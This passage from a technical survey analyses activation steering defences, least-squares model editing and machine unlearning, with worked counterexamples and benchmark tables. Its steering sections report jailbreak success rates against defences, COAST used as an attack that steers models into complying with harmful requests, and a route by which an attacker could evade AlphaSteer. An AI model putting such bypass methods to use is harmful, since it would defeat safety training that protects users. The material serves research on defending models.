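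Without the encoder, the safe region is convex. This version did not protect Ministral. Attacks succeeded 51.5 per cent of the time, averaged over seven methods, compared with 47.9 per cent with no defence and 1.7 per cent with the encoder. On Qwen2, both versions brought the average below 1 per cent. The Ministral result could mean that no convex region separates safe from unsafe activations well, or that the gradient steps failed to reach the region. Solving the linear program exactly would show which explanation is correct.

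### COAST: weighting the side effects

SaP counts a change of a given size as equally costly in every coordinate. COAST, which Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, charges more for movement in directions that the model uses heavily. It scales each activation h to length 1 and solves

minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h) subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = α

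Here d is a difference-in-means direction of length 1, and α is the desired alignment with it. The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. (This is the covariance plus a term for the mean.)

The objective is convex but the condition ‖x‖ = 1 is not, since the midpoint of two points on a sphere lies inside it. Without that condition, the weighted formula above would give the answer directly. With it, the problem is still solvable. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

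x = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(Σh − ½μd)

where λ and μ are unknown multipliers for the two conditions. The condition dᵀx = α fixes μ once λ is known, and ‖x‖ = 1 then leaves one equation in the single unknown λ. The equation can have several roots, so a solver has to find them all and keep the one with the lowest cost.

Nguyen and colleagues prefer a faster method. They start with Slerp, a simpler technique that rotates h towards d until the alignment is right, and then use gradient descent to reduce the objective among the points that meet both conditions. Their theorem that the continuous version of this descent always reaches the global minimum is false. A counterexample has h = (1, 0, 0), d = (0, 0, 1), α = 0.8 and a Σ with rows (1, 0, 1.5), (0, 10, 0) and (1.5, 0, 4). The descent starts at (0.6, 0, 0.8), where the objective is 1.76. It stays there because the objective is higher at every nearby permitted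 point, although it is only 1.28 at (−0.6, 0, 0.8). In their proof, they leave out the alignment condition when they work out where the descent can stop.

In the experiments, COAST takes only one gradient step. The result still meets both conditions exactly, because each step moves along the permitted set, but it is no longer guaranteed to be the least damaging change. The experiments also replace the fixed target with α times the absolute value of the activation's current alignment. Since α is between −1 and 1, an activation with alignment 0.2 gets a target between −0.2 and 0.2, so no choice of α can raise its alignment.

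Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST as an attack, steering four models to comply with harmful requests, so a higher success rate means less safety. At the same success rate, COAST kept up to 20 points more accuracy on general benchmarks than adding a fixed vector did. Averaged over all steering strengths, COAST and Slerp, which ignores Σ, were within about 2 points of each other on success and 0.3 points on accuracy for every model. Most of COAST's advantage over the fixed vector therefore comes from features it shares with Slerp, such as preserving the activation's length. Solving the problem exactly might show a benefit from weighting by Σ.

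Their other evidence for the weighting is that the weighted squared distance (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h) has a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on six benchmarks. But they produced these points by varying the steering strength, and stronger steering both increases this distance and lowers accuracy, so unweighted distance might correlate just as well.

### AlphaSteer: leaving harmless prompts alone

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, put the constraint on harmless prompts instead. They replace each activation h with h + λΔh, where Δ is a matrix, so the added vector depends on the input. If the columns of H_b are activations from harmless prompts and the columns of H_m are activations from malicious ones, Δ should solve

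minimise ‖ΔH_m − R‖² + c‖Δ‖² subject to ΔH_b = 0

Every column of R is the same vector, a difference in means that makes the model refuse. Under the constraint, steering adds nothing to the harmless activations. The first term of the objective penalizes the distance between what steering adds to the malicious activations and the refusal vector, and the second term keeps Δ small. The problem is convex, and Sheng and colleagues solve it by projecting onto the directions orthogonal to the activations in H_b and fitting Δ there with a least-squares formula. They do this once, and steering a new activation then needs only a matrix multiplication.

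If the constraint holds exactly for the sampled harmless activations, it also holds for every linear combination of them. In practice, Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest eigenvalues of H_bH_bᵀ as zero, so steering still slightly changes the activations on harmless prompts.

Refusal has no such guarantee, because Δ is only fitted to produce it on the training data. Suppose all harmless activations lie on the horizontal axis, all malicious training activations are at (3, 4), and c is negligible. Then Δ multiplies the second coordinate by a quarter of the refusal vector. A new malicious activation at (3, 2) gets half the refusal vector, and one at (3, 0) gets none. One at (3, −4) gets the negative of the refusal vector, which pushes the model towards complying.

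The tests used seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. "Utility" is the average score on four benchmarks that cover instruction-following, mathematics and willingness to answer safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Attacks blocked (%): unsteered | Fixed refusal vector | AlphaSteer | Utility: unsteered | Fixed refusal vector | AlphaSteer |
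|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

This is strong evidence that the constraint works, since the fixed vector stops nearly every attack but ruins the model for ordinary use. AlphaSteer's weakest result was on Llama, where it blocked only 63 per cent of attacks written in cipher. The fixed vector blocked all of them, so the refusal vector works on these prompts, and the likely problem is that Δ did not reproduce enough of it. The attacks were not designed to target AlphaSteer. An attacker who knew Δ could search for prompts whose activations Δ maps close to zero.

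### Linear control across layers

None of these three methods models what later layers will do to an edit. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) treats the layers as time steps of a system and steers it with the *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard tool in control engineering.

Let zₖ be the last token's activation at layer k and uₖ the vector added there, so that zₖ₊₁ = φₖ(zₖ) + uₖ, where φₖ is the layer's computation. Near a reference path, a small deviation δₖ approximately follows

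δₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖδₖ + uₖ

where Aₖ is the Jacobian, the matrix of the layer's partial derivatives on the path. The regulator minimises the sum of δₖᵀQₖδₖ and uₖᵀRₖuₖ over all layers, with this approximation as an exact constraint. The matrices Q and R set the relative cost of deviating and intervening. This is a convex quadratic problem, and a formula solves it one layer at a time, working backwards from the last. The answer has the form uₖ = −Kₖδₖ.

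Working backwards lets the regulator take later layers into account. Suppose the activation is a single number and there are two chances to intervene. The regulator minimises the square of the final deviation plus the squares of the two interventions. The best first intervention removes 82 per cent of the deviation if the second layer triples deviations, but only 0.5 per cent if that layer shrinks them to a tenth, because the layer then removes most of the deviation anyway.

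To steer a behaviour, Skifstad and colleagues set a target strength βₖ along a unit difference-in-means direction vₖ. The smallest change that reaches the target is (βₖ − vₖᵀzₖ)vₖ, by the same argument as for a single linear condition. Their controller multiplies this change by Kₖ before adding it. They compute each Kₖ once and reuse it for every prompt and token.

The regulator is optimal for the linearised model and a fixed reference path. The controller measures deviation from the nearest activation with the target strength, which differs for each input, so the optimality proof does not apply to it. Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the real network's activations can drift from a reference path. The bound depends on a constant Lₖ that limits each layer's curvature. They estimate Lₖ from a sample of runs, so the numerical bound is not guaranteed to hold, although it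 did in all ten test runs on Gemma 2 2B. A related bound on the strength of the behaviour does not include the target βₖ, so it can be correct only if the reference path already has the target strength.

The method cut toxic continuations from 5.1 to 0.12 per cent on Llama 3 8B, and from 3.3 to 0.12 per cent on Qwen2.5 14B. A simpler feedback controller with the same targets but no model of the layers cut them to 0.66 and 0.60 per cent, which suggests that looking ahead helps. MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the original, but perplexity on Gemma 2 2B rose from 9.0 to 12.3, so the text became less plausible.

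Steering towards truthfulness lowered MMLU scores more. On Qwen2.5 32B, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 55 to 85 per cent, while MMLU fell from 82.8 to 75.4. MMLU fell by a similar amount on the 14B model.

### How linear are the layers?

Reusing the same Kₖ for every input makes sense only if a layer's Jacobian is similar at different activations. Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them in pairs, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts on the same topic, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. An exactly affine layer would score 1 for every pair, so the middle-layer scores are weak evidence of linearity there, and developers often steer in those layers.

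The score also overstates similarity, because it compares the output directions that each Jacobian amplifies most but not the input directions that produce them. Suppose one matrix copies the first coordinate of its input to the first coordinate of its output, and another copies the second coordinate of its input to that same output coordinate. Their similarity is 1, even though they depend on different input coordinates.

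Neither this comparison nor the test of the bound shows how far from the reference path the linear model stays accurate. In theory, the error is at most ½Lₖ‖δₖ‖², a bound that quadruples when the distance from the path doubles. A direct test would move activations along the steering direction in increasing steps, up to the size of the controller's largest intervention, and compare each layer's real output with the linear prediction.

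### Safe activations, unsafe text

A model can still produce harmful text when its activation meets the constraint. The clearest evidence is a test of SaP against an adaptive attack that was not in its training data. Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, which uses the same learned region but replaces the next word with "Sorry" whenever the activation falls outside it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

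| Model | No defence | Steering into the region | "Sorry" when outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 100 | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 100 | 100 | 90 |

On Qwen2, most attacks got past even the simpler defence. Either their activations lay inside the supposedly safe region, or the model wrote "Sorry" and then complied. The first explanation is more likely, because the same defence held the success rate of the other eight attacks to about 3 per cent or less. If it is right, a better solver would not help, because there was no constraint violation to correct.

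SaP fails differently on Ministral. The simpler defence stopped every attack, so the region was enough to detect them, but 14 per cent succeeded when SaP steered the activations instead. Either the gradient steps did not reach the region, or they did and the later layers still produced harmful text.

COAST is a cleaner test because its edits meet their constraint exactly. The edits aimed to produce compliance, and their average success rate over the same range of settings was 52 to 55 per cent on the two Llama models but only 7 per cent on Qwen2.5 14B. The required alignment held at every edited location in all of these models, so the same kind of condition on activations can have very different effects on the text.

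A reply can satisfy the constraint at every token and still be harmful. The constraint restricts a single direction, and later layers can use any of the thousands of others. Skifstad and colleagues' controller edits only the last token, so attention to unedited tokens can partly undo the edit, as it did with concept erasure. Harm can also build up over a reply whose individual tokens all look safe. To find such cases, a developer can record whether the constraint held at every token and have a judge read the replies where it did. The share of those replies that are harmful measures how much the constraint leaves out.

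## Editing facts in a model's weights by least squares

*Model editing* changes a model's weights once, whereas steering changes its activations every time it runs. For example, an edit can make a model that completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" say "baseball" instead. Developers would like to correct false or outdated facts this way because retraining a large model is expensive. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the best-known editors of this kind, use a least-squares formula to change one or a few weight matrices.

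### A weight matrix as a table

Each layer of a transformer contains a small feed-forward network with two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the activation into a vector k. The second, W, turns k into Wk, which the layer adds to the activation. The editing methods treat W as a lookup table in which k is a *key* that identifies a subject and Wk is the *value*, the information stored about that subject. To change a fact, they take the key at the last token of the subject's name ("Jordan") and seek a matrix W + Δ that maps this key to a new value v.

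Many choices of Δ do this. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) picks the one that least changes the values of other keys. Let C be the average of kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary text, and let r = v − Wk be the *residual*, the change in value that the edit requires. The update, as He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, set out, is

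Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is the weighted smallest change from the previous section, applied to each row of W.

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced, makes many edits at once. Let the columns of K₀ and M₀ be the keys and values that the model already stores, and the columns of K₁ and M₁ the new ones. MEMIT minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − M₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − M₁‖²

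This problem is convex. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + M₁K₁ᵀ

Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best fit to the old pairs, so that WK₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ. Subtracting this leaves

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = M₁ − WK₁ and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ

The assumption isn't needed, because penalising the change ‖ΔK₀‖² directly gives the same formula. Nobody knows which keys a model stored in training, so MEMIT estimates C₀ as λC, where λ sets the weight on old knowledge and is typically 15,000.

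For a single new key k, MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. If the key is unlike those in the text sample, s is large and MEMIT makes almost the whole edit. If it resembles common keys, s is small and MEMIT makes a much smaller edit, which protects old values.

### Only the last step is convex

The formula takes the target values as given. MEMIT finds them by using gradient descent to search for a vector that, when added to the subject's activation, makes the new answer likely on average across prompts with random text in front. The answer's likelihood depends on the vector through all the later layers of the network, so the search is not convex and may settle on a poor target. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) limits the search to at most 25 steps in its MEMIT settings.

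MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues edited layers 3 to 8, which they had identified in tests as important for recalling facts. They worked upwards, at each step dividing the remaining change equally among the layers left to edit. They reran the model after each step because editing one layer alters the keys in the layers above. Each layer's update is the best one for its own targets, but there is no proof that the six updates together are the best way to make the edit.

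### AlphaEdit's approximate null space

MEMIT trades new facts against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, aim to remove the trade-off by allowing only updates that have no effect on old keys. Let P be the projection onto the directions orthogonal to every column of K₀, so that PK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

where V₁ contains the new target values and Kₚ the keys of earlier edits. This is again a least-squares problem, and the update added to W is

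ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

(AlphaSteer applies the same kind of constraint to activations.) In theory, if K₀ included the key of every token in a prompt, the later layers would receive exactly the same inputs as before the edit, so the model's reply could not change.

K₀ contains 100,000 sampled keys, while a key in Llama 3 8B has only 14,336 entries. That many varied keys normally span every direction. No direction is then orthogonal to all of them, so P is zero and AlphaEdit cannot make any edit. Fang and colleagues therefore treat eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ up to 0.01 as zero. This allows edits, but the theorem no longer applies to the matrix they use.

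A two-dimensional example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the layer outputs a single number and the preserved keys have second-moment matrix diag(1, 0.01), so a typical key is (1, 0.1). The new key is (0, 1), and the edit should raise its output by 1. With a threshold of 0.02, the method treats the second direction as empty. If the ‖ΔP‖² term has very little weight, the projected update is about (0, 1). (At full weight it would be (0, 0.5), which raises the output by only 0.5.) According to the theorem, preserved outputs should not change, but this update changes them by 0.1, both for the typical key and as a root mean square over all preserved keys.

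No other method could make the full edit with less damage, because any update that raises the output for (0, 1) by 1 must have 1 as its second entry. ROME's formula gives the same update, (0, 1). ROME and MEMIT include the damage in what they minimise, whereas AlphaEdit assumes it is zero. If a hundred such updates have the same sign, they add up to (0, 100) and change preserved outputs by 10, ten times the typical length of a preserved key. If their signs were random, the change would be about 1.

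*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured this leakage on Llama 3 8B as ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, where V₀ contains the original outputs for the preserved keys. The leakage kept growing over 2,000 edits and was often larger than MEMIT's.

### Remembering earlier edits

Editing in sequence is harder than editing in one batch, because a new edit can overwrite earlier ones. The Kₚ term in AlphaEdit's objective guards against this, and MEMIT can do the same by adding the keys of earlier edits to its matrix. Edit number t then becomes

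Δₜ = rₜkₜᵀSₜ⁻¹, with Sₜ = C₀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ

If keys and targets stay fixed, this *history-aware* update produces the same weights as making all the edits in one batch. The batch solution satisfies WₜSₜ = W₀C₀ + v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ. Subtracting the same equation for t − 1 gives WₜSₜ = Wₜ₋₁Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, and replacing Sₜ₋₁ with Sₜ − kₜkₜᵀ gives the update above. In a real model, each edit shifts later keys and targets, so the match is approximate.

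The history term has a very large effect. Liu and colleagues used CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. With the history term, 95.6 per cent of the edits succeeded and the model scored 59.8 on MMLU. Without it, no edits succeeded and the model scored 10.

To explain why general ability survives, Liu and colleagues also give a theorem that the history term makes the total change in the weights smaller, provided that no two updates have a negative inner product. That condition is not sufficient. In one counterexample, C₀ = diag(1, 0.1) and the keys (1, 0) and (3, 0.2) are edited in that order, with orthogonal residuals of length 1. The two updates have an inner product of zero, but the total change has length 0.61 without the history term and 0.66 with it. The history term did keep the total change smaller in their experiments, so the theorem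 describes a common pattern with exceptions.

Their own editor, BetaEdit, keeps AlphaEdit's projection but restores MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old keys. It also recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits to protect earlier edits. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact edits for which the new answer became the model's top choice. All three editors made one edit at a time and used the history term.

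| Model | Editor | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | MEMIT | 97.0 | 85.3 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | BetaEdit | 98.0 | 90.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J 6B | MEMIT | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-J 6B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
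| GPT-J 6B | BetaEdit | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

MEMIT outlasted AlphaEdit on two of the three models, so a penalty alone can protect a model better than a projection alone. BetaEdit was the only editor that still worked on all three after 10,000 edits, but on Llama 3 it reduced accuracy on unrelated facts from 21.8 to 10.2 per cent. It did better on ZsRE, a dataset of real questions and answers, where it succeeded on 96.6 per cent of 10,000 edits to Llama 3 without lowering accuracy on unrelated questions.

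These tests give each edit a different subject, which suits the method. The model processes "Michael Jordan" before the words that show whether the prompt is about his sport or his birthplace, so both prompts produce the same key at "Jordan". Two edits about Jordan therefore need one value that encodes both facts. Keys also overlap when they are taken from the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". When Liu and colleagues took keys this way in Llama 3, only 54.7 per cent of edits succeeded after 300 edits. After 2,000, the model had collapsed, even with the history term.

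Other researchers have seen similar collapses with larger batches. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested editors on Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. Most failed well before 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit lasted longest. The failures coincided with sudden changes in how evenly the rows of the weight matrix were spread across directions. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that AlphaEdit's fixed projection ignores directions that earlier edits used. Its method removes those directions from P after each batch, which improved stability in tests of up to 10,000 edits. But with an exact projection, each edit with a new independent key uses up one dimension, and each edited matrix in Llama 3 8B has at most 14,336 dimensions available.

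Heavy editing can also weaken safety training. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's success rates at 2,000 edits and continued to 10,000. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones that sound dangerous, held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply.

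Their measurements of the edits themselves are harder to interpret. After 5,000 edits, all four models preferred the new answer to the old one only about half the time, which is no better than chance. After 10,000, GPT-J was back to preferring the new answer 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3 8B 69 per cent. More edits would not normally reverse accumulated damage, so the results at 5,000 may contain an error.

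### Facts that follow from other facts

A table entry can be correct without the rest of the model using it. He and colleagues tested this with ROME on GPT-J. One edit changed the stored fact about the world's tallest building to the Eiffel Tower, and they then asked the model which country the tallest building was in. With edits at layer 5, the model gave the new fact 92.5 per cent of the time when the direct question was reworded, and gave the second fact (in this example, that the Eiffel Tower is in France) 90.8 per cent of the time. It answered the combined question correctly only 28.3 per cent of the time.

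When the edit changed the second fact instead, for example by moving the Burj Khalifa to Spain, accuracy on the combined question was 3.9 per cent. According to He and colleagues, the model works out which building is meant in its early layers and looks up the country only after layer 5, where the edit is. Editing layer 20 instead raised accuracy to 10 per cent for edits to the second fact but lowered it to 3.3 per cent for edits to the first fact.

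Copying each edit into six layers raised the average over both kinds of question from 16.1 to 31.6 per cent. It also reduced the share of related facts that the edit left intact, from 76.3 to 17.0 per cent on a separate test, and made the model's text repetitive. GPT-J is an old and weak model, so it would probably have failed many of these two-step questions even without editing.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides a better baseline, using three newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without writing out their reasoning, the models correctly answered 51 to 54 per cent of two-step questions that depended on facts learned in training. After fine-tuning on a new fact, they could state it at least 97 per cent of the time but correctly answered only about 30 per cent of the two-step questions that depended on it.

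To find out why, Shi took the activation at the end of phrases such as "the country of citizenship of" a named person and replaced it with the activation the model has when it processes the new country's name. On questions written as sentences to complete, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from between 21 and 28 per cent to about 55 per cent. The later lookup therefore still worked, but fine-tuning had not supplied it with the new country. Most of Shi's experiments concern fine-tuning, but AlphaEdit did move this activation towards the new entity, and two-step accuracy improved more when the activation moved further. Writing a fact where the model stores its own facts may therefore have an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

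Another approach is to edit the related facts at the same time. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4 per cent relative improvement over the best competing method on questions that take two to four steps. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else. The method also requires a list of the other facts to change, and a developer may not be able to foresee them all.

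### Tests that flatter the editors

Most published success rates are measured with *teacher forcing*. If the answer has several tokens, the test gives the model the correct earlier tokens before it predicts the next one. A model that is given "Massachusetts" can easily continue with "Institute of Technology", even if it would not have produced "Massachusetts" itself. Most tests also don't score anything the model writes after the answer.

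*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) varied the test conditions one at a time, editing a single fact in Llama 3 8B for each of 3,000 questions. The editing method ROME scored 98.5 per cent on the standard test. When the model wrote its own answers and these were cut to the correct length, a language-model judge accepted 95.4 per cent. When the answers ran until the model stopped generating, the figure fell to 47.8 per cent, or 55.6 per cent with instructions in the prompt. Most of the drop therefore came from text after the correct answer. For example, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model kept repeating Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name.

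Yang and colleagues found that editing methods succeed 38.5 per cent of the time in realistic use, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier reports. Their figure is an average over six methods on Llama 2 7B. It was lowered by two methods that did much worse than the rest, while ROME reached 58.5 per cent and MEMIT 55.2 per cent. Some newer work, including *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), treats free generation as a core test.

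AlphaEdit may have a particular problem with free generation. Suresh and Hariharan found that models wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits, even though their standard scores matched those in the original paper. A suspected fault in the released text-generation code may be part of the cause. Replacing that code appeared to fix the output of unedited models, but the edited models remained incoherent for reasons that are still unknown.

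AlphaEdit also failed on Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3, where the new answer beat the old one only about half the time. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward network before adding it to the activation, so the change that reaches later layers differs from the change in the table's value. Suresh and Hariharan suggest this as the cause but did not test it.

Tests of side effects have similar weaknesses. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked the unrelated questions in ZsRE on unedited Llama 3 8B. The model's answer matched the reference for only a third of them. On the others it still scored 37.6 per cent under teacher forcing, because many tokens are easy to guess from the ones before. Teacher-forced scores also changed little when the researchers strengthened the penalty for disturbing old knowledge.

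A stable score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that an edit left the model's knowledge intact. Fang and colleagues report that Llama 3 scored 31.9 per cent before 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit and 32.6 per cent after. On CounterFact, which checks whether the model still prefers the old answer for similar subjects, the score fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent. Liu, Xu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's full distribution over next words before and after editing, which needs no reference answers.

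### When a few edits are enough

These editors work reasonably well for a small number of corrections. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, single ROME edits to Llama 3 8B fixed 69 per cent of the questions that the model had got wrong, and single MEMIT edits fixed 65 per cent. Both methods succeeded on about 88 per cent of CounterFact edits, and side effects were minor. In the *BetaEdit* experiments, 300 MEMIT edits to the same model lowered accuracy on unrelated CounterFact facts only from 22.3 to 21.5 per cent.

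The edits are also quick to make and easy to undo. In one set-up, 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J took about nine hours, or roughly three seconds each. A developer who stores Δ can subtract it later, and a ROME update takes little space to store because it is the outer product of two vectors.

If corrections arrive over time, the developer can keep the original weights and a list of all the edits, and solve for the whole list again whenever it changes. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to put 10,000 ZsRE facts into GPT-J in one batch. The model recalled 96.7 per cent of them on the standard test and 89.7 per cent when the question was reworded, with almost no change on unrelated facts. But when Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to put 1,000 facts into Llama 3 8B in one batch, it scored below 30 per cent on their realistic test. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME and MEMIT succeeded on at most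 0.2 per cent, while a simple form of fine-tuning averaged 40.5 per cent across three models.

Before releasing an edited model, a developer can measure the leak directly by computing Δk for keys from text not used in the edit and comparing its size with that of Wk. The developer should also check the model's free-form answers, ask it questions whose answers depend on the edited facts, and repeat the refusal tests it passed before editing.

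## Removing the influence of training data with a quadratic approximation

The least-squares editors in the previous section change a model's answer about a chosen fact, while *machine unlearning* aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training examples. These may be private records whose owner has withdrawn consent, or data poisoned by an attacker. Retraining without them always works, but it takes a lot of compute. Developers can instead approximate the loss with a quadratic surrogate and find its minimum by solving one set of linear equations.

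Removing an example doesn't necessarily remove the information in it from the model. If a thousand web pages explain how to make a toxin and a developer removes one, even a perfect method produces a model trained on the other 999, which can probably give the recipe just as well.

### One Newton step

Let θ̂ be the trained parameters and L the total loss on the examples to keep. For a small change Δ,

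L(θ̂ + Δ) ≈ L(θ̂) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient of L at θ̂ and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If H is positive definite, the right side is a convex bowl, and setting its derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

Δ = −H⁻¹g

This is one step of Newton's method. If training reached a minimum, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero there, so −g is the sum of the deleted examples' gradients.

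A squared loss is quadratic, so the step is exact. Suppose the model is a single number θ, fitted by least squares to the data 1, 2 and 9, which gives their mean, θ = 4. Without the 9, the loss is (θ − 1)² + (θ − 2)², which has gradient 10 and second derivative 4 at θ = 4. The step is therefore −10/4 = −2.5, which gives θ = 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

*Influence functions* use the same formula with the Hessian of the full training loss. A developer can then reuse one inverse for every deletion, and the estimated effect of deleting a group is the sum of the estimated effects of deleting each member. In the example, the full second derivative is 6, so the estimate is 4 − 10/6 = 2.33. The step is too short because the Hessian still includes the curvature from the deleted training example.

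*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports the same underestimation in logistic regression on fixed features of images, text and sound. It was worst when there were few examples per parameter. The paper's correction computes a Newton step for deleting each example alone, then adds the steps. This gives the right answer for deleting the 9. For deleting both 2 and 9, it gives 2.5, which is closer than the 3 from influence functions but still above the true answer of 1, because each step assumes that the other example is still present. In experiments that deleted up to 5 per cent of the data, the corrected estimates stayed close to the results of retraining.

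A Newton step is not exact for convex losses that are not quadratic, but its error is usually smaller than that of influence functions. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse logistic regression with Gaussian features and a very large number of examples. When a developer deletes k random examples from a model with d parameters, and d is much larger than k, the error of influence functions is larger by a factor of roughly √(d/k). That is a factor of 10 for 1,000 parameters and 10 deletions. A second Newton step can reduce the error further. According to *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), a tenfold increase in both the number of examples and the number of parameters cuts the error of one step by a factor of about 3 and the error of two steps by a factor of about 32.

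### A loss with two valleys

Now suppose the loss after deletion is

L(t) = (t² − 1)² + 0.1t

and the deleted example had contributed −0.2t. The original loss was (t² − 1)² − 0.1t, which is lowest at t = 1.012. At that point L has gradient 0.2 and second derivative 8.3, so the Newton step lands at 0.988. This is very close to the nearest minimum, at 0.987, where the loss is 0.10. But the global minimum is at −1.012, where the loss is −0.10, and the quadratic fitted at 1.012 gives no sign of it.

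Whether the step has failed depends on what retraining would have done. Gradient descent started on the right would also finish at 0.987, but started on the left it would finish at −1.012. For a neural network, "the model that never saw the data" may therefore mean many different models. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that a Newton step lands near a local minimum if the loss around it is smooth and strongly convex. That minimum is guaranteed to be the retrained model only if the loss is convex everywhere.

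The quadratic may also not be convex. L curves downwards between −0.58 and 0.58, so a Newton step there moves towards a maximum. The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the Hessian. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a 2024 unlearning method that uses damping. Damping makes the quadratic convex but shortens the step. With a damping term of 8.3, the step from 1.012 ends at 1.000, still in the right-hand valley.

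### Certified removal

Even a tiny error in removing a training example can reveal that it was used. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a regression in which each training example has its own feature. With a penalty on large weights, a feature's weight is exactly zero if its example was never in the data. Leaving the weight at 0.001 instead of zero barely changes the predictions, but anyone who reads the weights can tell that the example was there.

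Their definition of *certified removal* therefore compares probabilities. For any set of possible models, the chance that the removal method produces one of them must be within a factor of e^ε of the chance that retraining does. At ε = 0 the two distributions are identical, and at ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. A looser version lets the probabilities differ by a further small amount δ. The certificate covers the distribution of a model's weights, unlike a robustness certificate, which covers a network's outputs on a set of inputs.

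To meet the definition, Guo and colleagues add a random term bᵀw to the training loss, where w is the weight vector and the entries of b are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. They delete an example with a Newton step, after which the loss on the remaining data has a small gradient u, whereas retraining would make it zero. The new weights are therefore the exact minimum of the same loss with b − u in place of b. If u is short compared with σ, both values of b are about equally likely, so the result of the Newton step looks like retraining with a different random draw.

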